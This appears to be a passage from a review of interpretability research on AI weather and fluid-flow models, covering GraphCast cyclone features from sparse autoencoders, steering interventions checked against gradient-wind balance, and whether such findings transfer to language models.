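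One feature in the trained network followed the extent of Arctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network inferred it, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that tracks only the time of year could also correlate with it. A stricter test would remove the average seasonal cycle from both the feature's activation and the ice extent, then check whether the feature still follows unusually icy years.

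They then changed the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. At each step they replaced the activations $v$ with $v + \gamma h d$, where $h$ is the feature's activation, $d$ is its direction and $\gamma$ ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Positive values of $\gamma$ strengthened the storm and negative values weakened it, but its path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase made the storm grow unrealistically.

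To check whether the altered storms were physically plausible, MacMillan and Ouellette used the approximate balance of forces around a cyclone:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta$$

The left side is the inward force from low pressure, calculated from the height $Z$ of a surface of equal pressure at distance $r$ from the centre. The right side contains the centrifugal effect of the circling wind $v_\theta$ and the effect of the Earth's rotation, whose strength is $f$. At about Ida's latitude, if the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, making it 10% faster requires a pressure slope about 20% steeper. An intervention that increased both the wind and the slope by 10% would therefore fail the test. The altered storms stayed in balance when the changes to the feature were moderate.

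This is stronger evidence that a network uses a feature than either the shear-flow or the cylinder study provides, but weaker than a simulator would allow. Another check is whether the forecast keeps gravity and vertical pressure in balance, but the reanalysis itself doesn't do so exactly, so small violations are hard to interpret. Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a stronger Ida to see what should have happened. MacMillan and Ouellette add that later layers may have repaired the altered state, so the balance could reflect those repairs as well as the feature.

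Retraining the autoencoder can also change which feature best matches cyclones. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer from different random starts and tested them on 205 cyclones. The median F1 score of the best feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and in one autoencoder the second-best feature scored only 0.027 lower. It would therefore be risky to call any one of these features GraphCast's cyclone feature.

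The general arrangement was more stable. In every autoencoder, several features were related to a cyclone's position, and some of them also matched its pressure pattern. That overlap may come from the storms themselves, because a cyclone's position is where the pressure is low, but Liu and colleagues say their analysis can't determine whether it does. In deeper layers, the best position features matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. This would be expected if GraphCast builds up its six-hour forecast from layer to layer, but they point out that such a match doesn't show that GraphCast relies on the features.

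### From flows to language models

Simulated tests are informative because they should be easy. If a probe meant to measure enstrophy tracks elapsed time instead, even though every field is recorded, a similar probe could fail the same way in a language model, where the error would be much harder to notice. Failing a test with a known answer is therefore a reason to trust a method less when the answer is unknown. As with planted mechanisms, this argument holds only if the test system is no harder for the method than the real one.

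Sparse autoencoders might well have more difficulty with a flow than with language. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* contrasts the discrete concepts of language with the continuous, evolving quantities of a flow. Most passages of text have nothing to do with Paris, so a feature for Paris can be zero nearly all the time, as the method requires. But every moving fluid has kinetic energy, so an energy feature would have to be active almost everywhere, or the autoencoder would have to divide the range of energies into bands and give each its own feature. Vorticity can be positive or negative, but a ReLU feature can't be negative, so the two directions of rotation need separate features. The unstable features that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found in Walrus may partly reflect this mismatch, so they are weak evidence that a language model would show the same instability.

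Success on a simulated flow is also hard to extend to language models, whose concepts nobody has listed. In a flow, researchers look for a few quantities that physicists have already named, such as energy, enstrophy and viscosity. If a method found all of them, researchers still couldn't estimate how many concepts it would miss in a language model. Rare concepts are a particular worry, because the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data mostly recovered the common directions.

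In one respect, language models may be easier to interpret than networks trained on fluid flows. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that people can describe linguistic concepts in words, but fluid dynamicists disagree about what counts as a coherent structure in a flow.

Some lessons, such as the need for an untrained control, depend very little on the subject matter. The readable directions described earlier, which have little effect on the output, appeared in both flow autoencoders and language models. But those studies used different procedures, so they don't measure how well a result on one kind of network predicts a result on the other.

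No published study appears to have compared how well the same interpretability method works on a flow surrogate and on a language model. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) comes closest. It studies a transformer that forecasts a physical system from earlier states in its input. Some of the transformer's activations correlated with the system's total energy, while a random baseline showed no substantial correlation. The correlations grew stronger with longer inputs. The study relates activations to a physical quantity in a type of network common in language research, but it doesn't include a flow surrogate for comparison.

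A direct test would be to rank several methods on flow surrogates, rank them again on language networks with planted circuits, and measure how far the rankings agree. There is some reason to expect the rankings to differ, since the ranking of attribution methods changed even between the two artificial tasks that Mamalakis and colleagues designed.
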